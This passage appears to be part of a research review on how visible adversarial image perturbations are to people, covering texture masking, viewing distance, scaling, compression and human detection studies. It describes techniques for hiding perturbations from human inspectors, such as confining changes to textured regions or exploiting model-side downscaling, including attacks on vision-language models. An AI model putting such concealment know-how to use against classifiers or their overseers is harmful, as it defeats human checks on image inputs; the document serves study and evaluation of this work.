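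Wu, Lin and colleagues measured thresholds on pictures of nine textures (*Pattern Masking Estimation in Image with Structural Uncertainty*, 2013). On six of them, the average threshold was between 28.6 and 33.6 grey levels, about ten times the value Chou and Li's formula gives for plain mid-grey. A perturbation of 8/255, or even 16/255, should be hard to see on textures like these.

Most photographs also contain smoother areas. In *Visibility of Noise in Natural Images*, Winkler and Süsstrunk tested 13 observers on greyscale photographs and a plain grey image, using a calibrated monitor in an otherwise dark room. They added random noise to the middle of each picture and asked which of two copies contained it, with the original on display for comparison. The detection threshold was always lower for plain grey than for any photograph. The dip from Legge and Foley's experiment did not appear,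 perhaps because none of the photographs was faint enough.

Observers said they looked for the spot where the noise was easiest to see. Winkler and Süsstrunk therefore slid a small square over the noisy region and recorded the lowest standard deviation of the grey levels inside it. For unfiltered noise, this minimum had a 95% correlation with the threshold (both on logarithmic scales). The threshold rose with about the 0.7 power of the standard deviation, close to the exponent for gratings. Measures of activity over the whole picture were not useful for predicting thresholds.

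The visibility of a perturbation of uniform strength therefore depends most on the smoothest part of the picture. An attack at 8/255 may be invisible across a forest but easy to detect in a patch of sky between the trees.

### Attacks that hide changes in texture

An attacker can hide changes by avoiding the smooth parts of an image. In *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018) divide each pixel's change by the standard deviation of the three-by-three block around it, then add up the results. Their attack repeatedly picks the pixels that change the classifier's output most relative to what they add to this total, so it concentrates its changes in textured areas.

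One demonstration uses two copies of a photograph, each with ten pixels changed by the same amount but in a different place. The two changes have the same Lp-norm for every p. The changed pixels are hard to find on a cluttered desk but easy to see on a black bag, even though luminance masking should make changes harder to see on a dark surface.

The evidence for the attack is weaker. Luo and colleagues tested no observers and relied on example pictures and their own distance measure. By that measure, their attack had an average distance of 52 on CIFAR-10, compared with 92 for the saliency-map attack of Papernot and colleagues. Their attack was designed to keep this distance small, so the comparison does not establish that people notice its changes less.

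GreedyFool combines the same measure of texture with Chou and Li's brightness formula and a weight for each colour channel. Liu and colleagues report that, in a study with 60 participants, its changes were less perceptible than those made by attacks based on existing pixel measures.

In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of placement more directly. They attacked each of 80 ImageNet photographs, four from each of 20 classes, in two ways. The ordinary attack repeated small gradient-sign steps over the whole picture until Inception v3 gave a chosen wrong label with 99% certainty. The other attack took the same steps only in complex regions, where the grey values around a pixel had high entropy, meaning they were varied and hard to predict.

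Each of 35 participants saw 240 pairs of pictures for five seconds each and answered "identical" or "different". A third of the pairs showed the original beside itself, a third showed it beside the ordinary attack, and a third showed it beside the hidden attack.

Participants nearly always called two copies of the original identical. On average, they called the hidden attacks identical to the original more than half the time, and the ordinary attacks less than half the time. The difference was about 2.3 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is very large.

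Göpfert and colleagues did not match the norms of the two attacks. This probably put the hidden attack at a disadvantage, because an attack confined to fewer pixels usually has to change each of them more. The result is therefore good evidence that placement can matter more than the size of the largest change.

However, they go too far in concluding that people did not perceive the hidden attacks as different from the originals. Their own statistical test showed that participants called hidden attacks identical less often than true copies. Participants also rarely called true copies different, so they were cautious about reporting a difference, and many of the hidden attacks they called identical may have been above the detection threshold.

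### Budgets that vary across the picture

A map of just noticeable differences can replace the single number in a budget. If Tᵢ is the modelled threshold at pixel i, the rule becomes |δᵢ| ≤ β × Tᵢ, where β sets the overall strength. This is still an L-infinity limit, but it applies after each pixel's change is divided by its threshold.

Wu, Shi and Lin describe a test of such maps with 26 people. They added noise to one photograph using each of five models, adjusting β so that the root-mean-square change was always about 10.5 levels. The participants compared each result with the original and rated how much better the original looked, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 3 (far better). The average ratings ranged from 0.34 to 1.38, though all five versions had the same L2 norm. Chou and Li's model scored 1.13. The lowest and therefore best score went to a model that Wu, Shi and Lin had developed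 with two colleagues. A test on one photograph is not enough to rank the models reliably.

Watermarking has used threshold maps for years. A watermark is a faint signal that identifies where an image came from, and a stronger one survives compression better. A threshold map lets the designer strengthen the watermark in foliage and weaken it in the sky. Winkler and Süsstrunk cite an earlier watermark whose strength was based on masking experiments on natural images.

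Artists sometimes add a perturbation to their work to stop image generators from imitating its style. The perturbation must be strong enough to disrupt the generator but hard for people to see. A threshold map can direct it towards brushwork, which hides it better than plain backgrounds do. Drawings in flat colours have few textured areas that could hide it.

### Edges, faces and attention

Masking models are often wrong at edges. Chou and Li's map also has a contrast part, which sets the threshold at 0.115 times the height of the local step in grey levels. The map uses whichever part gives the higher threshold. A clean edge between levels 80 and 180 gets a threshold of 11.5 levels, which allows the full 8/255. Wu, Lin and colleagues find that this method overestimates thresholds at edges and underestimates them in texture. They argue that a disturbance along an edge stands out because people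 can predict how the edge continues, which they can't do with a disordered texture. Regular stripes also mask less than expected from their contrast.

Standard deviation and entropy have the same weakness, because both can be high where two smooth areas meet. Göpfert and colleagues noticed faint traces of their hidden attack around strong edges. Luo and colleagues' measure would also favour changes along the outline of a handwritten digit, since the standard deviation is zero on the plain background.

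Texture can hide only a limited amount of noise. *Full RGB Just Noticeable Difference (JND) Modelling* (2022) compares models at an equal noise level and finds that putting more of the noise in highly complex regions can cause obvious distortion there.

The models also leave out what the picture shows and where people look. Wu, Shi and Lin list familiar objects, such as human faces, and attended regions as unsolved problems, because attention lowers the threshold where a person is looking. Sen and colleagues' participants noticed a change over the cat's eyes sooner than an equal change scattered across the picture. This fits the attention account, but clustering the changes may also have made them easier to see. A threshold map computed from local brightness and contrast would treat an eye and a similar patch of fur alike.

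## How the screen, viewing distance and image scaling affect visibility

A perturbation budget limits how much the pixel values in an image file can change. The contrast and fineness of the pattern that reaches the eye also depend on the screen, the room light, the viewing distance and any software that resizes the image. CIFAR-10 images, for example, are only 32 pixels wide, and people usually enlarge them.

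### One small picture at several sizes

Suppose a desktop screen has pixels 0.265 millimetres wide and the viewer sits 60 centimetres away. One degree of visual angle then covers 60 × tan(1°), or about 1.05 centimetres of the screen, which is about 40 pixels. Displayed at one image pixel per screen pixel, the picture is 8.5 millimetres wide, and its finest pattern, alternating columns one pixel wide, has about 20 cycles per degree.

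If the viewer enlarges the picture eight times, each degree of visual angle holds only five of its pixels. A perturbation that alternates between adjacent pixel columns then has 2.5 cycles per degree, which is close to the peak of human contrast sensitivity. Every norm of the perturbation stays the same because the file has not changed.

Barten's equation gives an estimate of how much this matters. The table uses a short version from *BiPMAP* (2022), a toolbox for predicting motion artefacts on displays, with the constants filled in. The table assumes a plain mid-grey background of 44 candelas per square metre, as before, and columns one image pixel wide.

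| Size and distance | Image pixels per degree | Cycles per degree | Threshold contrast | 8 levels, as a multiple of threshold | 1 level, as a multiple of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual size, 120 cm | 79 | 40 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Actual size, 60 cm | 40 | 20 | 1.6% | 9 | 1.1 |
| Enlarged 2 times, 60 cm | 20 | 10 | 0.49% | 28 | 3.5 |
| Enlarged 4 times, 60 cm | 10 | 5 | 0.26% | 54 | 6.7 |
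| Enlarged 8 times, 60 cm | 5 | 2.5 | 0.19% | 72 | 9 |
| Enlarged 16 times, 60 cm | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.20% | 70 | 9 |

Enlarging the picture by a factor of eight makes its finest pattern about eight times easier to detect. The lower spatial frequency accounts for a factor of about six, and the larger area accounts for the rest. A change of one grey level is near the detection threshold at actual size but nine times above it after the enlargement. Enlarging the picture further doesn't make the pattern easier to detect, because its spatial frequency is already below the peak of the sensitivity curve.

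The factor of eight depends on the choice of curve. A simpler formula that ignores size and luminance, given in *Quality Index for Stereoscopic Images by Separately Evaluating Adding and Subtracting*, yields a factor of more than 20. In a photograph, masking would also raise the thresholds at every size. Enlargement makes the perturbation and the surrounding texture coarser by the same factor, so the ratio of their frequencies stays the same.

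Moving back from the screen increases the number of cycles per degree. The viewer would have to stand 4.8 metres away to return the enlarged picture's finest pattern to 20 cycles per degree.

*Resolution limit of the eye* (Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk, 2024) measured the finest high-contrast patterns that people can detect. Its 18 observers looked at a screen that slid towards or away from them, which varied the fineness of the pattern smoothly without resampling the image. The average limit for light-dark patterns was 94 pixels per degree, or 47 cycles per degree, and some people reached 120 pixels per degree. On the desktop screen above, one-pixel columns shown at actual size reach those limits at viewing distances of 1.4 and 1.8 metres. An eight-level perturbation has much less contrast and would disappear at a shorter distance.

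For red-green patterns, the average limit was 89 pixels per degree, or about 44 cycles per degree, far above the 12 cycles per degree that Mullen found for isolated red-green patterns. Ashraf and colleagues did not adjust the colours to each observer's eyes, so some observers probably saw a slight difference in luminance as well as colour. Colours are not adjusted to ordinary viewers' eyes either, so a perturbation meant to change only colour may be easier to see than Mullen's limit suggests.

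### How the enlargement method changes the perturbation

Software that enlarges a picture has to calculate the extra pixels. Nearest-neighbour scaling repeats each original pixel to fill a block. Bilinear scaling takes a weighted average of the four nearest original pixels, which smooths the result. Bicubic scaling uses the nearest sixteen and gives some of them small negative weights, which keeps edges sharper than bilinear scaling does.

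All these methods are linear, so enlarging the original and altered pictures and then subtracting one from the other gives the same result as enlarging the perturbation alone, apart from rounding and values cut off at black or white. Each method's effect on a perturbation can therefore be calculated without knowing the picture. The table gives the results, in grey levels, of enlarging a picture eight times, starting from changes of plus or minus eight levels. For bicubic enlargement, it uses the common version.

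| Method | One-pixel columns: largest change | One-pixel columns: amplitude at 2.5 cycles per degree | Random noise: root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 8 | 10.2 | 8 |
| Bilinear | 7 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| Bicubic | 7.8 | 7.9 | 6.5 |

Nearest-neighbour enlargement produces sharp-edged bars whose main frequency component is 1.27 times as strong as the bars themselves, and the block edges add higher frequencies. Bilinear enlargement turns the columns into a triangular wave with a weaker main component. That component still has a contrast of about 11%, nearly 60 times the threshold in the previous table, so the choice of method matters much less here than the enlargement itself.

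Bicubic enlargement can also increase the largest change. Its negative weights let neighbouring changes of opposite sign add up. In the worst case, a perturbation of eight levels in the file becomes one of about 12 levels on the screen, which exceeds the 8/255 budget.

Web browsers often resize images automatically, especially on high-density phone and laptop screens, so participants in an online study may see the same file enlarged by different amounts.

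### When people and the model see different images

Researchers also commonly resize pictures before a model classifies them. Shah and Raj (2023), for example, resized and cropped all their ImageNet photographs to 224 by 224 pixels in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*. If an attacker perturbs the picture after this step, participants need to see the small cropped version. If they see the full photograph with an enlarged perturbation added, they are judging a different image from the one the model classified.

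If an attacker perturbs a photograph at full size, shrinking it for the model can remove the perturbation. Suppose the model's software halves a 448-pixel photograph by averaging each two-by-two block. A checkerboard that alternates between plus and minus eight levels from pixel to pixel averages to zero, so the model receives no perturbation, though a person who zooms in on the full-size photograph can see it plainly.

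If the software instead keeps only one pixel from each block, the attacker needs to change only a quarter of the pixels. The model then receives a change of eight levels in every value, while a person looking at the full photograph sees scattered dots. With an eightfold reduction, the attacker needs to change only one pixel in 64.

### Black level, room light and brightness

The simple conversion from grey levels to contrast assumes that a black pixel emits no light and that the screen reflects none. Mikhailiuk, Ye and Mantiuk (2021), in *The effect of display brightness and viewing distance*, use a more realistic model of a screen:

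luminance = (L_peak − L_black) × (v/255)^2.2 + L_black

L_peak is the luminance of white, and L_black is the luminance of black, which is a thousandth of L_peak. Room light reflecting off the screen adds another constant. In an office lit at 500 lux, a screen that scatters back 2% of the light adds about 3.2 candelas per square metre to every pixel.

These constants raise the average luminance without increasing the difference between light and dark, so they lower the contrast. The effect is small in mid-tones and large in shadows. The table gives the contrast of a pattern of ±8 levels. White is 200 candelas per square metre, except in the last column, where the viewer has dimmed it to 10.

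| Pixel value | No stray light | Dark room | 500-lux office | Same office, dimmed screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (shadow) | 73% | 60% | 15% | 1.0% |
| 128 (mid-grey) | 13.7% | 13.6% | 12.7% | 5.6% |

Room light can reverse which change is easier to see. For columns in the enlarged picture, Barten's equation gives the shadow pattern as about 120 times its threshold in the dark room and the mid-grey pattern as 72 times. In the office, the shadow pattern falls to about 50 times its threshold, and the mid-grey pattern falls only to 67.

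This calculation assumes that the viewer's eyes have adapted to the dark patch. In a real picture, brighter areas nearby would make the shadow pattern harder to see. Ashraf and colleagues note in the castleCSF paper that surroundings of a different luminance reduce sensitivity through glare and local adaptation. A white survey page around a small dark picture could have this effect.

Dimming a screen in a dark room hardly changes the contrast, but it lowers the viewer's sensitivity, especially to fine patterns. *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels* reports that extra light stops improving contrast sensitivity (Weber's law) at about 2 candelas per square metre for patterns of 0.5 cycles per degree, but only at about 200 candelas per square metre for patterns of 6 cycles per degree.

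Barten's equation gives similar results. At actual size, dimming white from 220 to 10 candelas per square metre raises the threshold for the small picture's finest columns from about 1.5% to 5.7%. After an eightfold enlargement, the same dimming only roughly doubles the threshold, from 0.19% to 0.36%.

### Rounding, dithering and compression

An attack usually calculates with fractions of a grey level, but an 8-bit file stores only whole levels. If the software rounds to the nearest level, any change smaller than half a level disappears. Some programs drop the fraction instead, so a value that the attack lowered from 100 to 99.9 becomes 99, and one that it raised from 100 to 100.9 goes back to 100.

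Carlini and Wagner found that rounding slightly weakened their adversarial examples, and they restored the attack's strength by adjusting one pixel value at a time. They add that rounding rarely matters for a one-step attack with a budget of 0.1, or about 25 levels. It matters more for small perturbations. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, showed that rounding can stop a perturbation from fooling a classifier, and they developed a rounding method that avoids this. A paper that reports the size of a perturbation before rounding may therefore describe an image that nobody can save as an ordinary file.

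Dithering preserves small changes that rounding would otherwise remove. The software adds random noise of up to half a level before it rounds, so a value of 100.3 becomes 101 in about 30% of pixels and 100 in the rest. The average stays at 100.3, but the image gains a faint grain. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) uses the same technique to produce coarse versions of images. Without the noise, the rounding error follows the content of the picture, like the bands in a smooth sky.

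A 10-bit screen has 1,024 levels from black to white, so each step is about a quarter of an 8-bit grey level. Columns of plus and minus one step around mid-grey have a contrast of about 0.43%. In the enlarged picture this is more than twice the threshold, so people could see a perturbation that an 8-bit file cannot store. The file and the software must also support 10 bits. An 8-bit file benefits from the screen only if the software calculates in-between values, as it does when it enlarges the picture smoothly.

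Lossy compression can remove a perturbation or strengthen parts of it. JPEG splits an image into 8×8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a fixed step. Suppose the step is 10 and the perturbation adds 2 to a wave's strength. If the original strength was 22, both versions round to 20, which removes the perturbation. If it was 24, the original rounds to 20 and the perturbed version to 30, so the difference grows from 2 to 10.

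*Feature Distillation* (2018) describes both outcomes and proposes an extra step of this rounding as a defence. In smooth areas, most fine waves are so weak that they round to zero with or without a perturbation. Fine noise in a clear sky, where people would most easily see it, is therefore among the first things strong compression removes. JPEG also usually stores colour at half the resolution of brightness, which averages away some fine colour changes. If a survey website recompresses the pictures researchers upload, participants may see a different perturbation from the one that fooled the model.

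### Measurements with compressed pictures and video

The best measurements of how viewing conditions affect visibility come from research on compression. Mikhailiuk and colleagues looked for the strongest JPEG or WebP compression that most people could not detect. They tested 19 observers on 20 photographs at 30 and 60 pixels per degree, with white at 10 or 220 candelas per square metre. Each observer first adjusted the compression until the picture matched the original, then repeatedly tried to find the compressed picture among three copies of the original. The researchers set the threshold at the quality where only a quarter of people could see the damage.

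Observers noticed the most damage on the bright screen at the shorter distance and the least on the dim screen at the longer distance. Brightness seemed to matter more than distance, but it varied by a factor of 22 while distance only doubled. Brightness made less difference for some pictures, usually those where observers spotted the damage in bright, smooth areas.

Mikhailiuk and colleagues also tested formulas and trained models that predict visibility. The most accurate was a neural network from *Predicting visible image differences under varying display brightness and viewing distance* (Ye, Wolski and Mantiuk, 2019). Its typical error was about 22 points on the 100-point compression-quality scale, compared with a typical spread of about 16 points between observers. So even a predictor that accounts for viewing conditions can have a large error for a particular picture.

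*Streaming across viewing conditions* (Hammou, Krasula and colleagues, 2026) compares viewing distances for streamed video more directly. Thirty volunteers watched two identical 55-inch televisions, placed 1.1 metres away (60 pixels per degree) or 2.2 metres away (120 pixels per degree). In some sessions one television was near and the other far. The volunteers chose which of two compressed videos looked more like the original, which they could view at any time. The researchers repeated the test with the videos' luminance reduced to an eighth.

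Moving the viewer farther away and dimming the screen both hid damage to the videos, and distance had the larger effect. For heavily compressed videos at reduced resolution, viewers would choose the version on a dim, distant screen over the one on a bright, near screen more than 91% of the time. Some moderate damage became invisible on the dim, distant screen. For one animated video, Hammou and colleagues estimated that 3 megabits per second on a dim, distant screen would give the same visible quality as 24 megabits per second on a bright, near one.

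*Fine-Grained HDR Image Quality Assessment* (2025) collected 34,560 ratings of compressed high-dynamic-range pictures, some with damage below the visible threshold. It combined plain comparisons with "boosted" ones, designed to make small differences easier to see. Studies of adversarial images may unintentionally have the same effect when they enlarge a picture.

Compression damage often consists of missing detail, blur and block edges, unlike adversarial noise. The sizes of the viewing effects for compression damage therefore do not apply to adversarial noise. Distance might matter even more for adversarial noise because much of it is very fine.

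No published experiment appears to have shown people the same adversarial images while varying the viewing distance, display or scaling method. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) fixed the viewing distance at about seven times the picture height. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) estimated visibility from example figures and put the L-infinity threshold for one attack at 100. A reader who zooms in on those figures might well set a lower threshold.

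### What a study should report

Some papers on human experiments report their viewing conditions well. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), participants sat 61 centimetres from the screen in a dimmed room and saw pictures 14.2 degrees wide for about 63 milliseconds. The researchers checked the timing with a light sensor. In *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (2022), a chin rest kept participants 50 centimetres from the screen, which was 80 centimetres and 3,440 pixels wide. That works out to about 38 pixels per degree.

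A study of whether people can see a perturbation should report at least the following:

- Image pixels per degree, after any enlargement. In an online study, participants can resize a rectangle on the screen until it matches a bank card, which gives the size of the picture, but the researchers still need to estimate the distance.
- The scaling method and factor, including any resizing by the browser or the model, and the format of the file that participants actually saw.
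- The display's calibration: its gamma, the luminance of white and black, its bit depth and the room light.
- Exposure time, and whether another image followed immediately, since a longer look lets people search the smooth areas where changes are easiest to find.
- Whether participants saw the original, and if so whether it appeared beside the altered picture or in the same place, where switching between the two can make a small change flicker.

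## How often people detect changes at the standard budgets

Experiments on altered pictures use four kinds of task. People either compare the altered picture with the original, judge whether a single picture is altered, pick the altered pictures from a set, or only name what a picture shows. Detection rates differ between tasks, even for the same pictures and budget.

Signal detection theory predicts how much detection rates can differ between tasks. An observer with a d-prime of 1 for some perturbation is right 76% of the time when forced to choose which of two side-by-side pictures is the altered one. When judging single pictures, the same observer flags 26% of the altered ones at a false alarm rate of 5%, and 56% at a false alarm rate of 20%. If exactly half of a large set is altered and the observer must pick that half, they find 69% of the altered pictures. If the observer only has to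 identify what the picture shows, the perturbation may make no difference.

Those gaps come from the scoring alone, but the task also affects d-prime. Without the original for comparison, people can mistake camera grain for an attack and miss a smooth change.

### Early estimates by eye

The first estimates came from researchers looking at their own pictures. For *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, they viewed a few hundred ImageNet photographs altered at different strengths. They put the visibility threshold for one-step gradient-sign perturbations at about 15 grey levels. With the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, the largest change could reach 100 levels before the perturbation became visible, but the average change at that threshold was also about 15. The largest change is far above the average because the attack concentrates its changes on the object.

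They called these values rough and heavily dependent on the image and the network. Fifteen levels is nearly four times the strength at which the typical participant in Sen and colleagues' study noticed a one-step attack on the panda.

Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, guessed a lower threshold. They studied 320-pixel photographs and treated budgets of up to 0.02, or about five levels, as small. From a preliminary look at their pictures, they speculated that people begin to notice the change at around 0.02 or somewhat above. In both papers, the people judging visibility knew which pictures they had altered, so neither estimate has a false alarm rate.

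### Comparing with the original

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tests perturbations that people could add to photographs of themselves to stop image generators from learning their faces. Twenty-six volunteers saw each altered face beside its original and said which one was altered or that the two were the same. Each volunteer judged 30 pairs at each of three budgets, for a total of 780 answers per budget. They identified the altered face 35% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

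The paper treats 35% as chance level because there were three possible answers. But every pair contained an altered face, so "the same" was never correct. A volunteer who never saw a difference and always said so would have scored zero, not 33%.

The 35% is hard to interpret because the paper does not break down the other 65% of answers. If people picked the wrong face as often as the right one and answered "the same" for the remaining 30%, they could not see the change. If they never picked the wrong face and answered "the same" the other 65% of the time, they saw about a third of the changes.

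We can still estimate a range if we assume that everyone who answered "the same" would have guessed blindly if forced to choose, and that nobody's true accuracy is below chance. The volunteers would then have been right 50% to 67% of the time at 4/255, 61% to 80% at 8/255, and 88% to 94% at 16/255. The usual threshold of 75% correct therefore lies between 4/255 and 16/255 for these faces, and could be above or below 8/255. People sometimes guess better than chance about a difference they think they cannot see, which would make the threshold a little lower.

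*IAP* (2025) shows that scores can fall far below one third when people can answer that they see nothing. It compares two patch attacks, which change only a small region of a picture. The 28 participants all had a background in machine learning, and 82% already knew about adversarial examples. For each attack, they saw ten pairs of pictures, with one altered picture in each pair, and could answer "left", "right", "both clean" or "both adversarial". They found 94.5% of the patches from the older attack and 4.2% of those from the new one, which takes visibility into account when placing the patch.

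Neither study included pairs of identical pictures, so neither measured how often people report a difference that isn't there. Göpfert and colleagues did include such pairs, and their participants rarely called them different.

### Judging a single picture

The largest test at the standard budgets comes from Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. They recruited 330 people online through Prolific. Each person judged 50 bird images, 224 by 224 pixels, one at a time. The images were ten photographs, each shown unaltered and altered with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The attacks targeted one of two image classifiers.

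Before they started, participants saw an unaltered picture and one altered at 8/255, as an example of a strong perturbation. They then saw a second unaltered picture with one altered at 1/255, as a warning that the difference can be hard to see.

Participants almost always missed the changes at 1/255. From 4/255 upwards they identified most altered pictures, and at 8/255 they identified more than 80%.

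Redgrave and Czajka plot the false alarm rate but do not discuss its value. It is unlikely to be above about 20%, because people rarely flagged pictures altered at 1/255 and should not flag unaltered pictures more often than those. The table shows what d-prime would be at several false alarm rates, assuming hit rates of exactly 50% and 80%. The true hit rates were higher, so these are minimum values.

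| False alarm rate | d′ at 4/255 | d′ at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The usual forced-choice threshold, a d-prime of about 0.95, is therefore probably near or below 4/255 for these bird images. This is good evidence against calling 8/255 imperceptible in general, because the participants did not have the original beside the picture.

Participants had some help, though. Each bird appeared in five versions, so they could compare a picture with a cleaner one they remembered. Four fifths of the pictures were altered, and the practice examples showed exactly what kind of noise to look for.

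An operator who mostly sees genuine photographs cannot raise a false alarm on every tenth one. At a false alarm rate of 1%, an operator with a d-prime of 2 would catch about 37% of the altered pictures. Redgrave and Czajka are therefore not justified in concluding that even untrained human operators could identify the cause of most model failures at 8/255.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a test in which people labelled 50 pictures as "perturbed" or "clean". Half were unaltered, and the other half had been altered with the paper's own attack, M-Attack-V2. Averaged over ten groups of participants, people flagged 42% of the altered pictures at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

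They also correctly accepted 98% of the unaltered pictures in the 16/255 test and 93.1% in the 8/255 test. The false alarm rates were therefore 2% and 6.9%, which gives

d′ = z(0.42) − z(0.02) = −0.20 + 2.05 = 1.85 at 16/255

d′ = z(0.274) − z(0.069) = −0.60 + 1.48 = 0.88 at 8/255

A d-prime of 1.85 is well above the detection threshold. The paper emphasizes that 58% of the altered pictures passed the human check at 16/255, but participants rarely called a picture altered unless they were sure. With the same sensitivity and a false alarm rate of 20%, they would have flagged about 84% of the altered pictures.

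The false alarm rate is also the least certain of these numbers, because 2% of 25 pictures is half a picture. D-prime would be about 1.55 if the true rate were 4% and about 2.1 if it were 1%.

False alarms more than tripled when the budget fell from 16/255 to 8/255, although the unaltered pictures were no noisier. People who cannot find obvious changes probably start to flag doubtful pictures. This raises the hit rate, so its fall from 42% to 27.4% understates how much harder the task became. Halving the budget cut d-prime by slightly more than half.

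Unlike a yes/no answer, a rating scale partly records how sure people are. *SCOOTER* (2025) uses a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real".

### Single faces and the L2 norm

Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, studied how well the L2 norm predicts detection. They altered photographs of faces so that a recognition system would no longer match them to the same person. Mechanical Turk workers first saw an unaltered face and a very strongly altered one. Each worker then judged whether each of ten faces had been digitally altered, and could answer that they couldn't tell. Eleven workers judged each face, and the researchers used the majority answer.

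The share of correct verdicts did not rise linearly with L2 size. For three of the four attacks, it stayed between 42% and 68% while the average L2 size ranged from 3.5 to 7.1. The fourth attack, Square, had larger perturbations because it always uses its whole budget. For Square, the share rose from 60% at an average size of 10.0 to 95% at 11.6.

Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues take this non-linear relation as evidence that L2 is a poor measure of visibility. But the relation would be curved even with a perfect measure, because detection is an S-shaped function of perturbation strength. The majority vote makes the curve steeper. If eleven independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time, and if each is right 70% of the time, the majority figure rises to 92%.

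Comparing attacks of nearly equal size gives better evidence. The verdict was right for 68% of faces in the test of the NES attack, at an average L2 of about 6.6, but for only 54% in the test of the Bandits attack, at about 6.7. Each percentage comes from roughly 100 faces, so the 14-point gap is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The gap agrees with the larger differences that Sen and colleagues found between directions.

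The percentages combine altered and unaltered faces, so we cannot separate hits from false alarms. If half the faces in a survey were unaltered, a worker who called every face unaltered would score 50%, and so would a worker who guessed at random. A cautious worker who caught a quarter of the altered faces, with 5% false alarms, would score only 60%.

Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues also noticed that people found the attacks most easily on brightly lit faces with a lot of visible skin. This fits the masking experiments, because smooth skin hides little noise.

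### Picking altered pictures from a set

In the 2026 paper's other experiment, ten people each picked the 20 most altered of 40 pictures. Because everyone had to pick half the set, the results can only rank the paper's four attacks, not measure how often people detect them.

Without the most obvious attack, people would have had to fill their quota with pictures from the other three, which would have raised the rates for those attacks. The design also made false alarms impossible, because there were no unaltered pictures to pick.

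M-Attack-V2 appears in both experiments at 16/255. People flagged 42% of its pictures when judging them one at a time and picked 32% when the same set included more obvious attacks.

The ranking is still informative because the paper also reports how much of the budget each attack used. The root-mean-square changes, converted to grey levels, were as follows:

| Attack | Root-mean-square change at 16/255 | Share of its pictures picked |
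|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 14.5 levels | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.6 levels | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 11.2 levels | 32% |
| M-Attack | 9.4 levels | 30% |

The two attacks that people picked least also made the smallest changes, so size explains part of the ranking. But people picked AnyAttack far more often than SSA-CWA, which made slightly larger changes, so the pattern of the perturbation must account for that difference.

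### Naming the object

In the fourth kind of task, people identify what a picture shows and are not asked whether it looks altered. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds and then asked which of nine kinds of animal it contained, such as dog, bird or crab. They used random noise to find out how large a perturbation can be before people start making mistakes.

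The supplement, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, puts this limit at an L2 norm of about 30. People misidentified the animal in 11.6% of the clean pictures and 13.4% of those with noise up to that limit. The standard errors are 2.6 and 3.0 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance, though a rise of several points is also possible.

These percentages include a correction for inattention. Easy trials, which an attentive person should always get right, showed how often each participant simply pressed a random button. If that happens on a fraction γ of trials and there are nine buttons, random presses add γ/9 to the rate at which the person chooses any given animal. The corrected rate is therefore

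p = (measured rate − γ/9) / (1 − γ)

The average γ was 4.9%, so the correction changes little.

The chart of these results labels an L2 norm of 30 as the "human perceptual threshold", which readers could easily mistake for the point where noise becomes visible. Each picture had 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1, so an L2 norm of 30 is a root-mean-square change of 30/√150,528 ≈ 0.077, or 19.7 grey levels. The noise was normally distributed, so the largest change in a typical picture would be about 90 grey levels, ignoring clipping at black and white. Changing every value in a picture of this size by the full 8/255 budget gives an L2 norm of only 12.2.

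Noise of this strength is plainly visible. On a mid-grey area, its root-mean-square luminance contrast is about 25%, even though independent changes in red, green and blue partly cancel. The pictures were about 6 degrees wide, at 37 pixels per degree, so much of the noise lay at high spatial frequencies. People can still name the animal because the shape of a dog or a crab remains visible at low frequencies.

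Perturbations within an L2 limit of 30 can also change what people call the object. Gaziv and colleagues also designed perturbations of this size using a classifier trained to resist attacks, and about 90% of the time people no longer identified the original animal. Sharif and colleagues' tests, in which people labelled altered CIFAR-10 pictures, also measure whether a change preserves the label.

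### Why the rates at 8/255 disagree

The table puts the results together. "Not measured" means that the experiment contained no unaltered pictures that people could wrongly flag.

| Study | Task | Images | Perturbation | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* | Compare with original | Faces | 4/255 | 35% | Not measured | Unknown |
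| Same | Same | Same | 8/255 | 60.8% | Not measured | Unknown |
| Same | Same | Same | 16/255 | 88.3% | Not measured | Unknown |
| *IAP* | Compare with original | Pictures with a patch | Two patch attacks | 4.2% and 94.5% | Not measured | Unknown |
| Redgrave and Czajka | Judge one picture | Birds, 224×224 | 4/255 | Over 50% | Probably under 20% | Probably over 0.8 |
| Same | Same | Same | 8/255 | Over 80% | Probably under 20% | Probably over 1.7 |
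| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* | Judge one picture | Photographs | 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 |
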